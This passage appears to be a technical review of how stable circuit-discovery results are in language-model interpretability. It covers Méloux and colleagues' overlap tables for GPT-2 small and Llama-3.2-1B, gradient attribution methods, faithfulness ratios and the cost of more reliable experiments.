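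Méloux and colleagues describe these effects as highly variable, but averaging over 100 independent prompts would give a standard error of 5% of the mean. That is precise enough to separate strong connections from weak ones, though not to rank connections with similar effects. Gradient estimates were noisier, with standard deviations often larger than the mean.

They then tested how much this variation changes the circuits that researchers report. They used three tasks: naming the right person, subject-verb agreement, and predicting a year later than one in the prompt. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to follow instructions. They made 100 bootstrap samples by drawing prompts at random with replacement from the original dataset, and searched for a circuit in each sample. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts.

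They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If the circuits are equally large, an index of 0.56 means that each shares about 72% of its connections with the other.

| Task and model | Bootstrap samples | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Names, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
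| Names, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Years, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Years, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Agreement, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |

The average overlap was 0.561 for bootstrap samples, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. This order is surprising, because bootstrap samples are supposed to imitate the variation between new datasets. The data or settings may have differed in some other way. On the name task in Llama, circuits from bootstrap samples disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. The bootstrap results are still evidence that circuits can be unstable, but they don't establish that resampling matters more than rephrasing.

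The paraphrase results also seem to conflict with the near-zero overlap between templates that Wu and colleagues found, but the two experiments measured different things. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts, while Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. If each dataset mixes several phrasings, the averages can agree even when the model handles each phrasing differently. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites the Méloux study as evidence that circuits change markedly with paraphrased prompts, although the study's average overlap of 0.799 is fairly high. The citation may refer to an earlier version of the results.

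Changing the method had a larger effect than changing the prompts. Méloux and colleagues found circuits in Llama-Instruct using seven combinations of settings, and measured how much each circuit overlapped with the most typical one. On the year task, the overlap fell to 0.086 when they took the median over prompts instead of the sum and used a different replacement value. On the name task, it was 0.071 when they averaged gradients in another way.

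These circuits do differ, but they are so small that a few connections account for a large part of the difference, and the index exaggerates it. The circuit with an overlap of 0.086 had 10 connections and the typical one had 28, so the index could not have been higher than 0.36. An overlap of 0.086 works out to three shared connections. On the name task, a circuit of nine connections shared one with a typical circuit of six.

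When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once for the year task in GPT-2 small, they obtained 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of them. The most common connection, from the second-to-last MLP block to the output, appeared in 91.5%. So the method finds some connections repeatedly, but the rest of the circuit depends heavily on the settings. Listing how often each connection appears would describe this better than presenting a single circuit.

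Some of the instability comes from how researchers estimate effects. The common gradient method that shifts the input in $K$ steps from an altered prompt to the original multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change during that step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\bigg|_k \,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

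Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 2 in the first of two steps and then stays there, and the gradient is 1 in the first step and 0 in the second. The common method multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, although the activation changed only while the gradient was 1. The new method multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step and adds the results, which gives 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2. To test it, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. The circuits from different sets overlapped more under the new method than under the common one, or about equally.

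They also found that a circuit's faithfulness can look very poor even when the circuit differs little from the full model. Faithfulness is a ratio, so it becomes unreliable when the full model's score barely changes. If the model's score changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the ratio is 21 instead of the ideal 1, but the difference is only 0.2. Dividing an interaction by a joint effect close to zero causes the same problem. It is safer to average the interactions and the joint effects separately, then divide the first average by the second.

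Rankings of single neurons can be much more stable than the circuits in the table. Liu and colleagues split their prompts randomly in half and chose 50 neurons using each half, and 47 were the same. The metric mattered more, since the overlap fell to 30% when they replaced its refusal word with an entirely different one.

### What more reliable experiments cost

Testing all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small on 100 prompts takes 17 minutes at 1,000 forward passes per second. The table shows what each improvement would add with a standard error of 0.2 logits.

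| Improvement | Extra computation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use the same prompts in every run | none | usually a smaller standard error |
| Calculate an interval for every interaction | none, if the experimenter saves the score on each prompt | shows how large each interaction could be |
| Apply the Bonferroni correction | none | the threshold rises from 0.39 to 0.91 |
| Bring the corrected threshold back to 0.39 | about 450 more prompts, or 78 minutes | finds weaker interactions |
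| Retest the 100 strongest pairs on 1,000 new prompts | at most 4 minutes | a corrected threshold of 0.22 for those pairs |
| Search 5,000 random sets for matched controls | 8 minutes | separates the identity of the units from the severity of the damage |

Retesting on held-out prompts gives the most benefit for the effort. It removes the exaggeration in the first estimates and needs a correction for only 100 tests instead of 10,296. But it can't recover a real interaction that was too weak to be among the 100 retested. The new prompts should include new templates, because prompts from the old templates test only whether the result holds for the same kinds of sentence.

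*Conditional Co-Ablation* took several of these precautions. The researchers used separate prompts to score the heads and to measure how much each head repaired. The average correlation between score and repair had a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.20. Controls also need to be repeated. When the researchers froze eight random heads, the average loss was 0.27 with a reported spread of 0.37, so a single random set could have made the chosen heads look much better or worse by comparison.

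For circuits, Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 bootstrap samples and tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one of the eight combinations in their bootstrap results, agreement in GPT-2 small, reaches that minimum. Resampling can take little extra computation if the experimenter has saved each connection's score on every prompt, because each new sample then only requires averaging the scores and selecting connections again. When the prompts come from templates, the experimenter should resample whole templates.

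*Certified Circuits* aims to guarantee that a circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the dataset. This could keep a few unusual prompts from changing a conclusion, but the guarantee wouldn't cover kinds of prompts far outside those limits.

A paper can list what nobody has tested without any further computation. Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small, for example, leaves all 487,344 triples untested. Once the single and pairwise results are available, each triple needs only one more ablation, so testing 1,000 random triples on the same 100 prompts would take less than two minutes. If none of them had a detectable interaction, the $3/n$ rule would put the upper limit at 0.3% of all triples, which is still about 1,460. The experiment would also not test any of the model's 36,864 MLP neurons.
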